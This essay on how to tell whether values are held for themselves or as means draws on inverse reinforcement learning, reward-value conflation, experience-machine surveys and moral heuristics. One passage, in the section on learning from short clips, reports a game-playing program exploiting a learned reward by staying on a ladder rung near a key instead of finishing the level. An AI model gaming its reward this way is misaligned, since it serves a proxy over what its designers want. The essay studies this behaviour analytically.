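The observer can usually learn much more from two settings. Cao and colleagues proved that if the same rewards produce behaviour in two sufficiently different settings, the observer can recover the rewards, except for an unknown constant added to all of them. That constant doesn't favour any choice over another, so it doesn't matter for telling means from ends. The settings may differ in what actions lead to or in how much the agent discounts the future. Roughly, they are different enough when the only made-up function v that could explain the behaviour in both is one that gives every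 situation the same worth.

*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a necessary and sufficient condition, and shows that a change in discounting is enough only in some settings. For example, if nothing Alice did affected what happened next, an observer would learn nothing new from a change in her patience. An experimenter who can choose the settings can learn more. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) studies an experimenter who picks a series of environments in turn and watches the agent's optimal behaviour in each.

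These results are encouraging, but they depend on strong assumptions, including that the observer has precise data. Cao and colleagues warn that when the two settings are nearly alike, small errors in the observed frequencies can produce large errors in the inferred rewards. If Alice's tablet supplied only a fiftieth of the health benefit, the lead of vegetables would fall from 4 to 3.84, and an observer would need to see a very large number of lunches to notice.

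Another assumption is that the rewards stay the same in both settings. This can still allow for conditional terminal values, such as Nora's honesty if she values it for itself only where people trust her. If the description of each situation includes whether people trust her, the reward for telling the truth can differ between situations while the list of rewards stays fixed, but the observer has to know that trust belongs in the description.

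The most troublesome assumption here is that the agent plans well. Suppose Alice has eaten vegetables for thirty years because they were healthy, and has a stored evaluation of them that she no longer thinks about. She takes the tablet, believes what the doctor told her, and goes on eating vegetables. The mathematics then assigns a reward to eating vegetables, because that is the only way to make her behaviour look like good planning. These are the ends a good planner would need to act as Alice does, but they may not be Alice's ends if she is following a heuristic.

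### What people pay to keep a decision

Watching whether Alice switches tells us only whether any value is left when the usual benefits are gone. An experimenter can also put a price on that remaining value. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, did this for the right to make one's own decisions. This right is useful because people who decide for themselves can choose what suits them. The experiment tested whether people also value it apart from that benefit.

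One volunteer, the principal, had the right to choose between two projects and decide how much effort to invest. More effort cost more but made the project more likely to succeed. The principal could also hand the decision to a second volunteer, the agent, by naming the lowest effort she would accept from him. His decision counted if he had chosen at least that much effort; otherwise, hers did. A principal who cared only about the results should name the level of effort at which keeping the right and giving it up were equally good for her.

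The principals later put a cash value on some lotteries. One lottery had the same chances and payments as keeping the right to decide, and another had the same chances and payments as handing that right to an agent who made the lowest effort the principal would accept. The lotteries involved no decisions, so their value depended only on the money.

Suppose a principal values the lottery that matches keeping the right to decide at 100, and the lottery that matches handing it over at 117. When she named her lowest acceptable effort, she treated the two prospects as equally good, so she was giving up 17 to keep the right. On average, the second lottery was worth about 17 per cent more than the first, and a large majority of the principals valued the right beyond what it earned them.

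The design compares each person's valuation of one lottery with her own valuation of the other. A general dislike of risk would affect both, so it is a poor explanation for a difference between them. Fear of a lazy agent is also a poor explanation, since the right passed to the agent only if the agent made the effort the principal had asked for.

Other explanations are harder to exclude. The principals named an effort in one task and a price in the other, and people often value the same thing differently when asked in a different way. They may have felt luckier when the decision was theirs, even though the effort fixed the chance of success. They may also have been using the heuristic "keep the decision yourself". It is a good rule in ordinary life, where people who let strangers decide for them often do worse, and someone who has learned it may follow it in a laboratory where it costs her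 money.

The right to decide could also be a means to something other than money. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux, 2020) reports experiments in France and Japan designed to separate three motives: wishes for independence from other people, for power, and for self-reliance. Volunteers in both countries again put a significant value on the right to decide. Self-reliance was the only motive with a significant effect in either country, which surprised the researchers.

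If that is right, people who pay to keep a decision may be paying for self-reliance. The decision is a means to self-reliance if making decisions gradually *produces* a self-reliant character, and in that case better training could replace it. But it seems more likely that making one's own decisions is part of relying on oneself, as honesty may be part of friendship. Either way, "intrinsic value" in these experiments means value beyond the payments. A value can be intrinsic in this sense without being terminal, because deciding may have other benefits besides the one the experimenter removed.

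Someone could try the same method on Nora by offering her money to tell a lie that she knows would harm nobody and wouldn't make anyone trust her less. If she turned down £40 and accepted £60, avoiding that lie would be worth about £50 to her. This would measure her objection better than her saying that lying is bad in itself. But it still wouldn't show whether her objection came from a terminal value or from a stored evaluation she had never questioned.

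### Getting stuck on the means

It might seem harmless to mistake a means for an end, as long as the means usually leads to the end. Marklund and colleagues show that a small mistake of this kind can ruin everything. They write r for the true rewards and V* for the value of being in each situation, which is the total reward that someone who acts in the best way can expect from there on, measured against her long-run average. A mistaken set of rewards, r̂, *conflates* the two if there is a number β, greater than 0 and at most 1, for which

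c r̂ + k = (1 − β) r + β V*

The numbers c (which must be positive) and k only change the unit and the zero point. The important parameter is β, the degree of conflation. If β were 0, the rewards would be correct. If β is 1, the full value of what a situation leads to is counted as value the situation has in itself.

Their example has three situations. In the common situation, which is worth 0, a person waits for an opportunity. When one comes, she moves to the means and loses 1. She can then stay there, losing 1 more each step, or go on to the end, which is worth M. After reaching the end, she goes back to waiting. If M is 20 and the average wait is 100 steps, a full round takes 102 steps on average and gains her 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 a step. Nothing else she could do would gain her more.

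Suppose someone wrongly gives the means a reward of 1 instead of −1, but gets everything else right. Under these mistaken rewards, the full round earns 21 in 102 steps, or about 0.21 a step, while staying at the means earns 1 a step. A person who follows them will stay at the means forever and actually lose 1 at every step, the worst possible result.

The mistaken reward is only a twentieth of what the end is worth, and even 0.2 would be just enough to cause the trouble. Here are the true rewards, the values (counting the common situation as 0) and the rewards that result when β is 0.1:

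| Situation | True reward | Value | Reward with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The means | −1 | 18.6 | 0.96 |
| The end | 20 | 19.8 | 19.98 |

The means has a high value because the end comes right after it, so mixing in a tenth of that value turns a penalty into a reward. Here, even a β slightly above 0.06 would keep her at the means. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, the same thing happens if the end is worth enough and the wait is long enough.

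This result depends on the long wait. If the wait lasted only one step, a round would take three steps and seem to earn 21, or 7 a step, and nobody would stay at the means for a reward of 1. So the danger arises when people can reach the end only rarely but can have the means as often as they like, and when the means is unpleasant or worthless without the end. Mill's miser fits this description if he hates going without things and keeps saving anyway. Nora's honesty doesn't fit it well, because she can tell the truth and enjoy people's trust on the same day, so she would lose little by treating honesty as an end.

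A potential of the kind Ng and colleagues described would also avoid the trap. Ignoring discounting, a potential of 2 at the means would add 2 when the person arrived there and subtract 2 when she left. She would get nothing extra for staying, so she would still go on to the end.

### Learning what people want from short clips

The mistake can arise from a common way of teaching a computer program what people want, which is to show people two short clips of behaviour and ask which they prefer. The usual method assumes that people judge each clip only by the rewards in it, but people also look ahead. If Alice sees one clip of herself eating vegetables and another of herself eating ice cream, she may choose the vegetables because of how she expects to feel next year.

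Marklund and colleagues consider the case where each clip shows a single step, both clips start from the same situation, and the comparisons link all the situations together. They prove that if people judge a clip by its rewards plus the value of where it ends, a program with unlimited data will learn the value of each situation, give or take a constant, and treat it as the reward, which is complete conflation (β = 1). In the three-situation example with an average wait of 100 steps, the program would then stay at the means whenever the end was worth more than about 1.01. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind would not correct this error, just as observing another thousand of Alice's lunches would not show why she likes vegetables.

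With longer clips, the program would learn a mixture of reward and value instead. Marklund and colleagues expect the same trouble there, since slightly conflating the two can be enough to cause it, but their proof covers only one-step clips. They showed the effect of slight conflation only in the three-situation example. They also think their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real cases, where a mistaken reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value.

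A real case from 2018 looks very similar. Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained programs to play video games using rewards learned from people. In one of the games, *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder to get to a key. The program climbed to the top rung and stayed there, where it could keep collecting the learned reward for being close to the key, whereas finishing the level would have ended the game.

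## Does it matter that a value began as a guide to happiness?

Thought experiments and choices can both fail to show whether Nora values honesty for itself or follows a heuristic. The history of the value might offer further evidence. If people came to care about honesty, truth or achievement only because doing so made them happy, perhaps happiness was their real end all along. Philosophers have debated this inference mostly in discussing a thought experiment called the experience machine.

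### Nozick's machine

The American philosopher Robert Nozick introduced the experience machine in 1974 and described it again in 1989. It can give a person any experiences she likes, such as writing a great poem or loving someone who loves her back. She can choose experiences for the rest of her life, and once she is on the machine she won't remember choosing them. Nobody needs her in the real world, because everyone else can have a machine too. Nozick thought that most people would still refuse.

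The usual argument from this case starts from the premise that life on the machine would be at least as happy as life off it. If people wanted only happiness for its own sake, they would have no reason to refuse. They do refuse, so they must also want something else for its own sake, and the obvious candidate is contact with reality. Nozick also concluded that a good life involves more than feeling happy.

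Silverstein's *In Defense of Happiness* (2000) accepts the first conclusion and rejects the second. He thinks Nozick got from one to the other by using the word "matters" in two senses. Something can matter to a person in the sense that she cares about it, or in the sense that it makes her life go better. To separate the two, Silverstein imagines that tobacco companies add a chemical to cigarettes that makes nearly everyone crave smoking for its own sake. People get no pleasure from smoking and neglect everything else for it, but they turn down a cure because all they want is the next cigarette. It is hard to believe that smoking makes their lives go better.

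So wanting something for its own sake doesn't prove that it is good for the person who wants it, though it may be some evidence. Silverstein agrees that any account of a good life has to start from what people want. He therefore needs a separate explanation of why they want contact with reality.

### How happiness could produce a dislike of deception

Silverstein starts with a theory of desire from the philosophers Richard Brandt and Peter Railton. On this theory, a desire gets stronger when acting on it makes a person happy and weaker when acting on it makes her unhappy. In time she comes to want, for their own sake, some of the things that have made her happy. For example, someone might take up philosophy because he enjoys it and continue even after he stops enjoying it. Mill explained the desire for money in much the same way, and he thought such things become parts of a person's happiness.

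Silverstein adds Henry Sidgwick's observation that people who care only about their own happiness tend not to find it. Someone who sees his friends purely for the pleasure it gives him is unlikely to have close friends. Experience therefore weakens the desire to pursue happiness directly and strengthens desires for things like friendship and independence.

People learn to dislike deception in the same way, because it nearly always ends in suffering. A woman whose husband hides his debts from her is content until the bailiffs arrive. After enough such experiences, people want to know the truth for its own sake. Deception on the machine doesn't lead to suffering, since nobody on it ever finds out. But people still dislike it, just as Cushman's volunteers didn't relax even though the gun was fake. On this account, people would refuse the machine even if happiness were the only thing that was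 good for them. Silverstein concludes that their refusal doesn't count against hedonism.

The philosopher Roger Crisp, who also defends hedonism, compares two lives that feel exactly the same. In one, a person writes a great novel and makes important scientific discoveries. In the other, she has the same experiences on a machine and accomplishes nothing. Crisp concedes that most people will recoil from calling these lives equally good for the person living them. Like Silverstein, he tries to explain this reaction by its origin. A writer who cares whether her novel is any good will probably get more enjoyment from writing, over the years, than one who only wants to feel successful. If so, we would expect people to value accomplishment for itself even if only happiness were good for them.

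None of this shows that people value truth or accomplishment only as a means. Silverstein says that people want some things other than happiness for their own sake, and he counts contact with reality among them. So contact with reality is a terminal value for most people even if his whole account is correct. But he denies that it is *good* for them in itself. If hedonists are right, someone who loves the truth for its own sake is like Langton's miser.

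Buscicchi (2021), in *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure*, objects that Silverstein's argument can't fully explain why people refuse to enter the experience machine unless they always aim at pleasure, which seems false. But the argument requires only that past happiness caused their desire for reality, which is easy to confuse with the claim that they aim at pleasure. A woman who learned to love the sea on happy childhood holidays may now go sailing in freezing rain without looking for pleasure.

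### Why people refuse

So far the argument has taken it for granted that people refuse the machine, and that they do so because they care about reality. The philosophers Felipe De Brigard and Dan Weijers, and later Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven, tested this by putting various versions of the choice to volunteers. Buscicchi reports these results:

| Researchers | What people had to decide | Result |
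|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Whether to go on Nozick's machine | 84% refused |
| Hindriks and Douven | The same, with a shorter description | 71% refused |
| Hindriks and Douven | Whether to go on the machine to escape an almost entirely unpleasant future | 26% accepted |
| De Brigard | Whether to leave the machine for a real life in prison | 13% left |
| Weijers | Which life is best for a stranger who has spent half his life in each | 55% chose the machine |
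| Hindriks and Douven | Whether to take a daily pill that makes nearly every experience pleasant | 53% accepted |

De Brigard reversed Nozick's question by asking volunteers to imagine being told that they had been connected to an experience machine all along, by mistake. They could stay connected and forget they had been told, or return to their real lives as inmates of a maximum-security prison. Only 13 per cent chose to return. The usual explanation is status quo bias, a tendency to prefer things as they are, which would also lead people to refuse Nozick's machine.

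The prison makes this hard to interpret, because someone can care a great deal about reality and still not want to go to prison for it. But when Hindriks and Douven offered the machine as an escape from an unpleasant future, just over a quarter of people took it, so the unpleasantness of prison may not be the whole explanation. De Brigard also tried versions without the prison. In one, Mr Smith said nothing about what the real life was like, and in another it was the life of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. About half the volunteers stayed on the machine in each.

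The Monaco version is the best evidence that people are attached to the life they already have, since leaving would give them both reality and luxury. But this attachment may not be a bias. Someone who stays may be thinking of her husband and children, whom she would never see again. Wanting them more than luxury isn't obviously irrational, even if she now believes they are part of a program.

Weijers tried to remove the advantage of the familiar life. He asked people to choose for Boris, a stranger who has just learned that he has spent half his life on a machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened on the machine. Told to ignore the effects on anyone else and say what would be best for Boris, 55 per cent of people chose the machine.

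Buscicchi thinks status quo bias best explains most refusals of Nozick's offer. The shift is large, but people may give more weight to comfort when they choose for a stranger than when they choose for themselves. Nearly half also thought Boris should choose reality, where he had most of his worst experiences. This suggests that many people give reality a good deal of weight, even when both lives are equally familiar.

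Weijers also asked people to explain their answers to Nozick's original question. Of those who refused the machine, 34 per cent ignored part of the description, for example by worrying that it would break down, and 10 per cent imagined things the description didn't include, such as a frightening machine. These people weren't judging reality in isolation. But at least 56 per cent of those who refused made neither mistake, which is about 47 per cent of everyone he asked.

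Philosophers do no better. Guido Löhr found that 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality made such mistakes, compared with 39 per cent of the other people who chose it. One philosopher, for example, wrote, "I cannot ignore my husband and son."

Hindriks and Douven's pill leaves a person in the real world with her real friends, and only changes how pleasant she finds it. While 29 per cent of participants accepted the machine, 53 per cent accepted the pill. The 24-point difference is a rough guide to how many people refuse the machine because it cuts them off from reality. Those who also refuse the pill must object to something else, perhaps to feeling cheerful at a funeral. People who refuse the machine could have the same objection, so we can't assume they all refuse it in order to stay in touch with reality.

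A person might even refuse because of the happiness she would miss. *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* (Bramble 2016) suggests that the machine might be unable to give people the full pleasures of love and friendship. Bramble points out that someone who doesn't really love us tends to get small things wrong, such as when to be patient or when to make a joke, and that we can miss out for years without knowing why. Buscicchi replies that Nozick's description rules this out, because the machine gives the experience of loving and being loved. He is right about the description, but people who find Bramble's suggestion plausible may have trouble accepting it when they imagine the machine.

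### Adam and Bill

Lin's *How to Use the Experience Machine* (2015) argues that we should ask which of two lives is better for the person living it, not whether anyone would go on the machine. In his example, quoted in Fanciullo's *Reviving Hedonism* (2020), Adam lives a good life in the real world, of the kind available in Western countries. Bill spends his whole life on a machine that runs without human help, and after his birth nobody knows he exists. Their experiences are identical. Lin expects many people to agree with him that Adam is at least somewhat better off than Bill. If happiness were the only thing that is good for people, the two would be equally well off.

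This avoids several of the problems with Nozick's case. Nobody has to give up a familiar life or leave a family behind, and the machine can't break down or leave out the pleasures of love, because Bill feels whatever Adam feels. Lin thinks it gives us some reason to reject hedonism but doesn't refute it.

Buscicchi objects that comparisons like this make one option irrational to choose, which he calls the Freebie Problem. Suppose Nora is 95 per cent sure that only happiness is good for her, but thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that living in reality would add 10 to the value of her life. She would then expect Adam's life to be better than Bill's by 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. She loses no happiness by choosing Adam's life, so her choice shows only that she isn't certain that happiness is all that's good for her. If Bill's life were happier by 1, she would choose Bill's.

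This is a good objection to any version that asks people which life they would choose. Lin asks which life is better, and someone could answer that without hedging, but an observer can't easily tell whether they have. It would help to make Bill happier in small steps and see when people change their minds. Bartling and colleagues used a similar method to put a price on the right to decide.

Hedonists can also extend Silverstein's explanation to this case. Fanciullo imagines that your friend Ann has let you down every time you asked her for anything, but is certain to give you the lift to hospital you now need. You know that you can count on her today, but you still feel that you can't. Fanciullo thinks our feeling that Bill is worse off is similar. In ordinary life, someone as badly deceived as Bill would have a lot of suffering ahead of him, and we go on feeling that he is badly off even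 though we know he won't suffer.

Silverstein says we shouldn't trust our intuition that reality is good in itself, because we got it from a process that rewards whatever leads to happiness. Lin replies that this argument would also discredit our intuition that happiness is good, since all our intuitions about what is good reflect desires that came from the same process. Silverstein also argues that it would be a mysterious coincidence if all our desires pointed towards happiness and happiness were not the only thing good in itself. Lin answers that it would be just as mysterious if our desires happened to develop in line with the one thing that is good. If we learned that they developed in line with whatever spreads our genes, we wouldn't conclude that spreading our genes is the only good.

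Fanciullo tries to remove the mystery by defining enjoyment in terms of desire, so that to enjoy an experience is to take yourself to be getting something that genuinely attracts you. On this view, desire and enjoyment are two parts of one thing. If enjoyment is also the only good, it is no accident that experience trains our desires to lead to it. Our intuitions will then be reliable in most cases and fail only in stories like Lin's that break the usual link between deception and suffering.

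This answers the charge that Silverstein's argument would undermine every intuition about value, but only for someone who already accepts hedonism. Fanciullo himself says that how our desires develop is not by itself evidence for or against hedonism. His definition may also help hedonism's opponents. Bill enjoys his evenings because he believes he is with friends, and friends are what he wants, so it's natural to say that he hasn't got what he wants.

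### Evolution's ends and a person's ends

Silverstein's explanation is about what one person learns during her life. People often make a similar argument about how our species evolved. They say, for example, that parents love their children because love helps to pass on genes, so the love is "really" for the sake of the genes.

Evolution has no goals, so saying that love is "for" passing on genes is shorthand for an explanation. Parents who cared for their children had more surviving descendants than parents who didn't, so the tendency to care spread. A mother's own goals are a separate matter. If she learns that her daughter can't have children, she has no reason to love her less, but she would have one if she loved her as a means to having descendants.

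Yudkowsky says that organisms carry out adaptations rather than pursue fitness, which is roughly success in leaving descendants. The taste for sugar evolved when ripe fruit was a valuable and scarce food. People still have that taste now that sugar is cheap and bad for their teeth, and they eat cake because they want sweetness, not descendants. Many also use contraceptives without feeling that they have missed the purpose of sex.

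A creature that valued only passing on its genes would still eat, so it isn't obvious why evolution didn't produce such creatures. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that nature sets no reward function for living things, so evolution must have led them to develop their own preferences. But it doesn't follow that they would value anything besides having descendants.

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, used computer simulations to study the question. They started with a measure of fitness, which is the designer's aim, and tried many reward functions on a learning program, each of which set what the program would seek. They then scored the program on fitness, regardless of what it had been seeking, and looked for the reward function that produced the highest score.

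In one of their simulations, a program earned fitness only for the time it spent not hungry, but it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. It did best when its rewards depended on thirst as well as hunger. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) summarises their general conclusion, which is that the best rewards depend on what the environments have in common and on what the learner is like.

An invented example shows why the learner's limits matter. Suppose a program gets two moves, and its designer wants it to eat as much as possible. On each move it can pick a fruit worth 1, or it can pick up a stone and use it on the next move to crack a nut worth 5. The program looks only one move ahead. If its only reward is food, it picks fruit twice and gets 2. If the designer adds a reward of 2 for picking up a stone, it picks up the stone, because 2 is more than 1, and then cracks the nut, because 5 is more than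 2, so it gets 5 units of food. A program that could look two moves ahead would have done this without the extra reward.

The designer cares only about food, so the stone is a means for him. But it is an end for the program, which doesn't consider nuts when deciding whether to pick up a stone. If somebody took all the nuts away, it would go on picking up stones when it could be eating fruit. So something can be a means in the designer's plan and still be an end for the creature he designs. A designer sometimes has good reason to give a creature ends that differ from his own, because the creature can't see far enough ahead to serve his aim directly.

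People can't always foresee what will help them survive. If evolution gave them a dislike of deception or a love of knowledge because these usually helped, that explains why they would value honesty and knowledge for their own sake. The same applies to ends that a person learns. Nora's parents may have raised her to love honesty because they thought it would make her happier, but if they succeeded, she values it for its own sake.

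### Street's dilemma

A value can remain terminal even if its origin makes people wonder whether it should be. Arguments that use a value's origin to cast doubt on it are called debunking arguments, and Joshua Greene has used one against some moral rules. The American philosopher Sharon Street gave the best-known general version in 2006, in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*.

Street was arguing against realism about value, the view that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks of them. She starts from the claim that natural selection has greatly influenced what people judge to be good. Realists have to explain how this influence is related to the truth about value. If the two are unrelated, it would be an extraordinary coincidence for evolution to have led people to the right answers. If realists say that evolution favoured people who could detect what was really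 good, they are making a scientific claim, and Street thinks a better explanation is that people who judge that they should look after their children tend to have more grandchildren, whether or not the judgment is true.

As Lin notes, Street thought a similar dilemma would arise for any causal influence on the content of our value judgments. It would therefore apply to Silverstein's account of learning from happiness as well as to evolution.

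Debunking arguments are awkward for hedonists who use them against other values. Animals that don't mind being burned are less likely to survive, so natural selection can explain why people judge pain to be bad at least as easily as why they judge deception to be bad. If such an explanation is enough to discredit a judgment, it discredits judgments about the value of pleasure and pain as well as those about truth and accomplishment.

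Some hedonists answer that pain is different, because we don't need to rely on an inherited opinion about it. A person with a bad toothache can tell that it is bad from how it feels. She can't tell that deception is bad in the same way, because a successful deception feels just like the truth. This answer has some force, but a critic can grant that she knows how the toothache feels and still ask how she gets from that to the conclusion that it is bad whatever anyone thinks of it. Evolution would have inclined her to draw that conclusion too. Even if the answer succeeds, it shows only that pain is bad, and hedonists need a further argument to show that nothing else is.

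Street concluded that realism is false and that what is valuable depends in some way on what people value, not that nothing is valuable or that fitness is the only good. For someone who accepts this, the fact that Nora's love of honesty has a cause is no objection to it, because there was never an independent fact for her to get wrong. A debunking argument threatens her claim that honesty is good whatever anyone thinks, but it can't show that she doesn't care about honesty.

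### What an origin can show

If Silverstein is right that all desires come from experiences of happiness, that is a reason not to use this origin to tell ends from means. Suppose an observer thinks Nora's honesty is equally likely to be terminal or a heuristic, and then learns that it began with her parents' praise. If all terminal values and heuristics begin in some such way, he has learned nothing about which kind hers is, and his credence that it is terminal stays at 0.5. But if 60 per cent of terminal values and 90 per cent of heuristics begin this way, his credence should fall to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.45) = 0.4. These percentages are invented, and nobody seems to know the real ones.

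A value's origin matters more if it includes a belief the person still relies on. If Nora's grandmother taught her that God punishes liars, and Nora still tells the truth because she believes this, her honesty is at least partly a means to avoiding punishment. Losing her faith would give her a reason to reconsider it. But if she lost her faith twenty years ago and has cared about honesty ever since, the old belief explains only how she came to value it.

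A value may not be instrumental even if happiness still sustains it. Silverstein admits that if philosophy went on making him miserable, he would eventually stop wanting to do it. But he may still have wanted to do it for its own sake. Friendships also fade when people never see each other, and people don't usually value their friends as a means to seeing them. An instrumental value depends on a belief about what it leads to, and a desire that would slowly fade without happiness may not depend on any such belief.

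Knowing how a value began is most useful for deciding what to test. If people learned to dislike deception because they usually find out and suffer, a fair test needs a deception that is never discovered and causes no suffering, as in Lin's case. If Nora's honesty began with praise, she can ask herself whether she still cares about telling truths that nobody would ever praise her for. The origin also suggests that a value is likely to go wrong where following it no longer brings the original benefit, as when a taste for sugar becomes more of a risk in a supermarket than it was in a forest.

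Suppose Nora learns that she came to love honesty because honest children in her family were happier. This gives her a reason to reconsider whether she minds lies that would make nobody unhappy. If she doesn't, the history helps explain why she once thought she did. If she does mind them, the history is no reason to conclude that she only ever wanted to be happy. She may still wonder whether honesty deserves to be one of her ends, but she would have to ask the same about happiness.

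## Are moral rules heuristics for well-being?

Nora's honesty may have begun as a guide to happiness in one family. Utilitarians think the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. They have often claimed that ordinary moral rules, such as "don't lie" and "keep your promises", are heuristics for everyone's well-being, even if the people who follow them don't think so. If they are right, Nora and most other people are wrong to call lying bad in itself.

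### Sidgwick on common sense

In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick argued carefully that moral rules are heuristics for well-being, describing common-sense morality as unconsciously utilitarian. He looked at when people make exceptions to their rules and what they do when rules conflict. These cases test the view better than the fact that telling the truth usually does good, which most moral theories would predict.

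Honesty was one of his examples. He thought most people would lie to a sick person if the truth might cause a dangerous shock. Once they allow that, he couldn't see how they could decide which other well-meant lies to allow, except by weighing the good each lie does against the damage to people's trust in each other. He also noticed that when two duties clash, people ask which one it would do more harm to neglect. When they disagree about how to interpret a rule, each side defends its reading as the more useful, even if both call the rule self-evident. And where the moral codes of two countries or periods differ, the same acts have usually affected happiness differently, or people have differed in how well they foresaw the effects.

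Sidgwick saw utilitarianism as the adult form of morality, which moral thinking had been growing towards. He didn't think that people had once calculated happiness and then forgotten doing it. His argument therefore doesn't depend on how the rules began.

The exceptions are his best evidence, because someone who cared only about honesty would have no reason to lie to the invalid. But someone who valued honesty and other people's well-being, each for its own sake, would also lie if she thought the shock would be worse than the lie.

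To tell these explanations apart, we need a case where breaking a rule does only slightly more good than keeping it. The British philosopher W. D. Ross gave one in 1930. A man can keep a promise to one person, producing 1,000 units of good, or break it to help someone else, producing 1,001. The other effects of the two acts are equally good, so a loss of trust can't make the difference. Ross thought the man should keep his promise. Many people would agree, and if promises matter only for the good they do, Sidgwick would need to explain this judgment.

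### Hare's two levels

The British philosopher R. M. Hare argued in *Moral Thinking* (1981) that people reason about morality at two levels. At the intuitive level, they follow fairly simple rules they learned as children, and feel guilty when they break them. At the critical level, they set the rules aside and use the facts and everyone's preferences to work out what would be best. An archangel, Hare's name for a being with unlimited knowledge and no selfish bias, would need only critical thinking. Human beings are short of time, can't foresee much, and easily persuade themselves that a convenient lie is best for everyone. So if they think critically about how to bring up their children, they will teach them firm rules.

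*How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) illustrates this reasoning with political terrorists. Most of them believe they are serving the greater good, but in hindsight nearly all were wrong. People would therefore do better never to commit terrorism, even when it seems worthwhile.

Hare could say that the man in Ross's example feels it is wrong to break his promise, even when breaking it would do one more unit of good, because he was brought up well and no parent could teach a child to keep promises in every case except that kind. Hare didn't think intuitions suited to ordinary life were good evidence about invented cases.

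The person who follows the rule may still value it for itself. Bernard Williams, another British philosopher, objected that people can't easily see honesty as a useful device and also be committed to it firmly enough for it to be useful. If Nora thought of the rule against lying as a tool, then whenever a lie looked attractive she would be tempted to check whether the rule was the right tool. Parents who follow Hare's advice may therefore do best to raise a daughter who values honesty for itself. Honesty would then be a means in their plan but an end for her, just as picking up stones was an end for the program but a means in the plan of its designer, who wanted it to eat nuts.

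Hare thought people could switch from intuitive to critical thinking when they were calm. If Nora decides at such a time that honesty matters only for its effects, and sees her guilt about harmless lies as a side effect of a good upbringing, then honesty is a means for her, even if she rarely thinks of it that way. So Hare's theory could be true whether or not honesty is a terminal value for her.

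### Air bags and babysitters

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick argued in 2002 that people often answer a hard question by answering an easier one, usually without noticing. They called this attribute substitution and used it to explain how heuristics work. The target attribute is what a person wants to know, and the heuristic attribute is what she judges in its place. For example, someone who wants to know whether suicide or murder kills more people may judge which comes to mind more easily. Newspapers report murders more often, so she may wrongly answer murder.

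Nora might do something similar with lies. She may be trying to judge whether a lie would leave people worse off. That is hard to predict, so she may instead judge how much it resembles the lies her parents punished.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2005) argues that moral heuristics are widespread and produce moral errors. He thinks people make these errors when they treat a sensible generalisation as a principle in its own right and use it where the reasons for it don't apply.

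His clearest example comes from experiments in which Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff asked people to choose between two equally priced cars. In a serious accident, drivers of the first car had a 2 per cent chance of dying from the crash. Drivers of the second had a 1 per cent chance of dying from the crash and a further 0.01 per cent chance of being killed by the air bag. For every 10,000 serious accidents, that is 200 deaths in the first car and 101 in the second. More than two-thirds of people chose the first car. People who saw a plain choice between 2 per cent and 1.01 per cent preferred the smaller risk, so the others hadn't misunderstood the figures.

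Sunstein thinks they were following a rule against rewarding betrayal. The rule works well for a babysitter who steals, but an air bag can't betray anyone. He admits that some people may simply dislike the idea of dying from a safety device. But people want air bags to stay alive, and few would stand by their choice once they saw that it meant 99 more deaths to avoid one. This is a convincing case of a heuristic because everyone agrees on the goal.

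Sunstein's examples about punishment are harder to interpret. Jonathan Baron and Ilana Ritov asked people to set penalties for companies whose vaccines or birth control pills had harmed someone. In one version, a higher penalty would make companies try harder to produce safe products. In another, it would probably drive the product off the market and leave people with less safe ones. Most people, including a group of judges, set the same penalty in both. They may not have thought about the consequences, or they may have believed that wrongdoers deserve a certain punishment whatever the consequences. Someone with that belief would be right, by her own standards, to ignore the difference between the two versions.

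### Values that people call absolute

Many people say they would never trade some of their values for anything else. In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) proposed that these values come from rules about action, so people care about their own part in a transaction as well as its results. Lim and Baron found such values in Malaysia, Singapore and the United States, where people called them absolute and got angry when others violated them. This didn't seem to be just posturing or strong feeling.

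Some of people's answers about protected values are odd if they care about outcomes. Those who say forests are beyond price tend to think that destroying a large forest is no worse than destroying a small one. They also tend to think they shouldn't buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if buying them would not affect the share price or what anyone else does. People who valued forests for their own sake should mind losing a large one more. These answers make more sense if people are following a rule about their own actions, which they might hold either for its own sake or as a heuristic.

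Baron and Leshner ran seven experiments to see how firmly people hold these values. In one of them, 50 students considered 13 actions, such as cutting down an old forest or electing a politician who had made racist comments. They said that 57 per cent of the actions were unacceptable no matter how great the benefits. An interviewer then asked them to think of benefits that would make each action they had ruled out acceptable, and they did so for about half. But they dropped only about 10 per cent of their absolute prohibitions.

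A later experiment used a control group and got a larger effect. Among people who thought about exceptions to half of the items, the share of those items that they called absolute fell from 48 to 34 per cent. For the other items, the share hardly changed, going from 46 to 47 per cent. People didn't conclude from the exceptions they considered that their other rules might have exceptions too.

Across the experiment, people who had called a value absolute thought of an exception in 33 of 51 cases, and in 17 of those they gave up the absolute claim. But 20 of the 33 exceptions involved sacrificing something to save more of the same thing, such as letting one species die out to save several others. A person who values species for themselves should accept that exchange. Accepting it shows that her rule isn't absolute, but it doesn't suggest that she values species for the sake of human well-being.

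Baron and Leshner also asked about risk. In one experiment, 49 people judged whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. Some of them said, about a particular harm and benefit, that the wheat was acceptable only if there was no harm at all, or not even then. Here is how often people approved it when the benefit was certain:

| Chance of harm | Cases without a protected value | Cases with a protected value |
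|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 86% | 43% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72% | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 10% |
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 8% |

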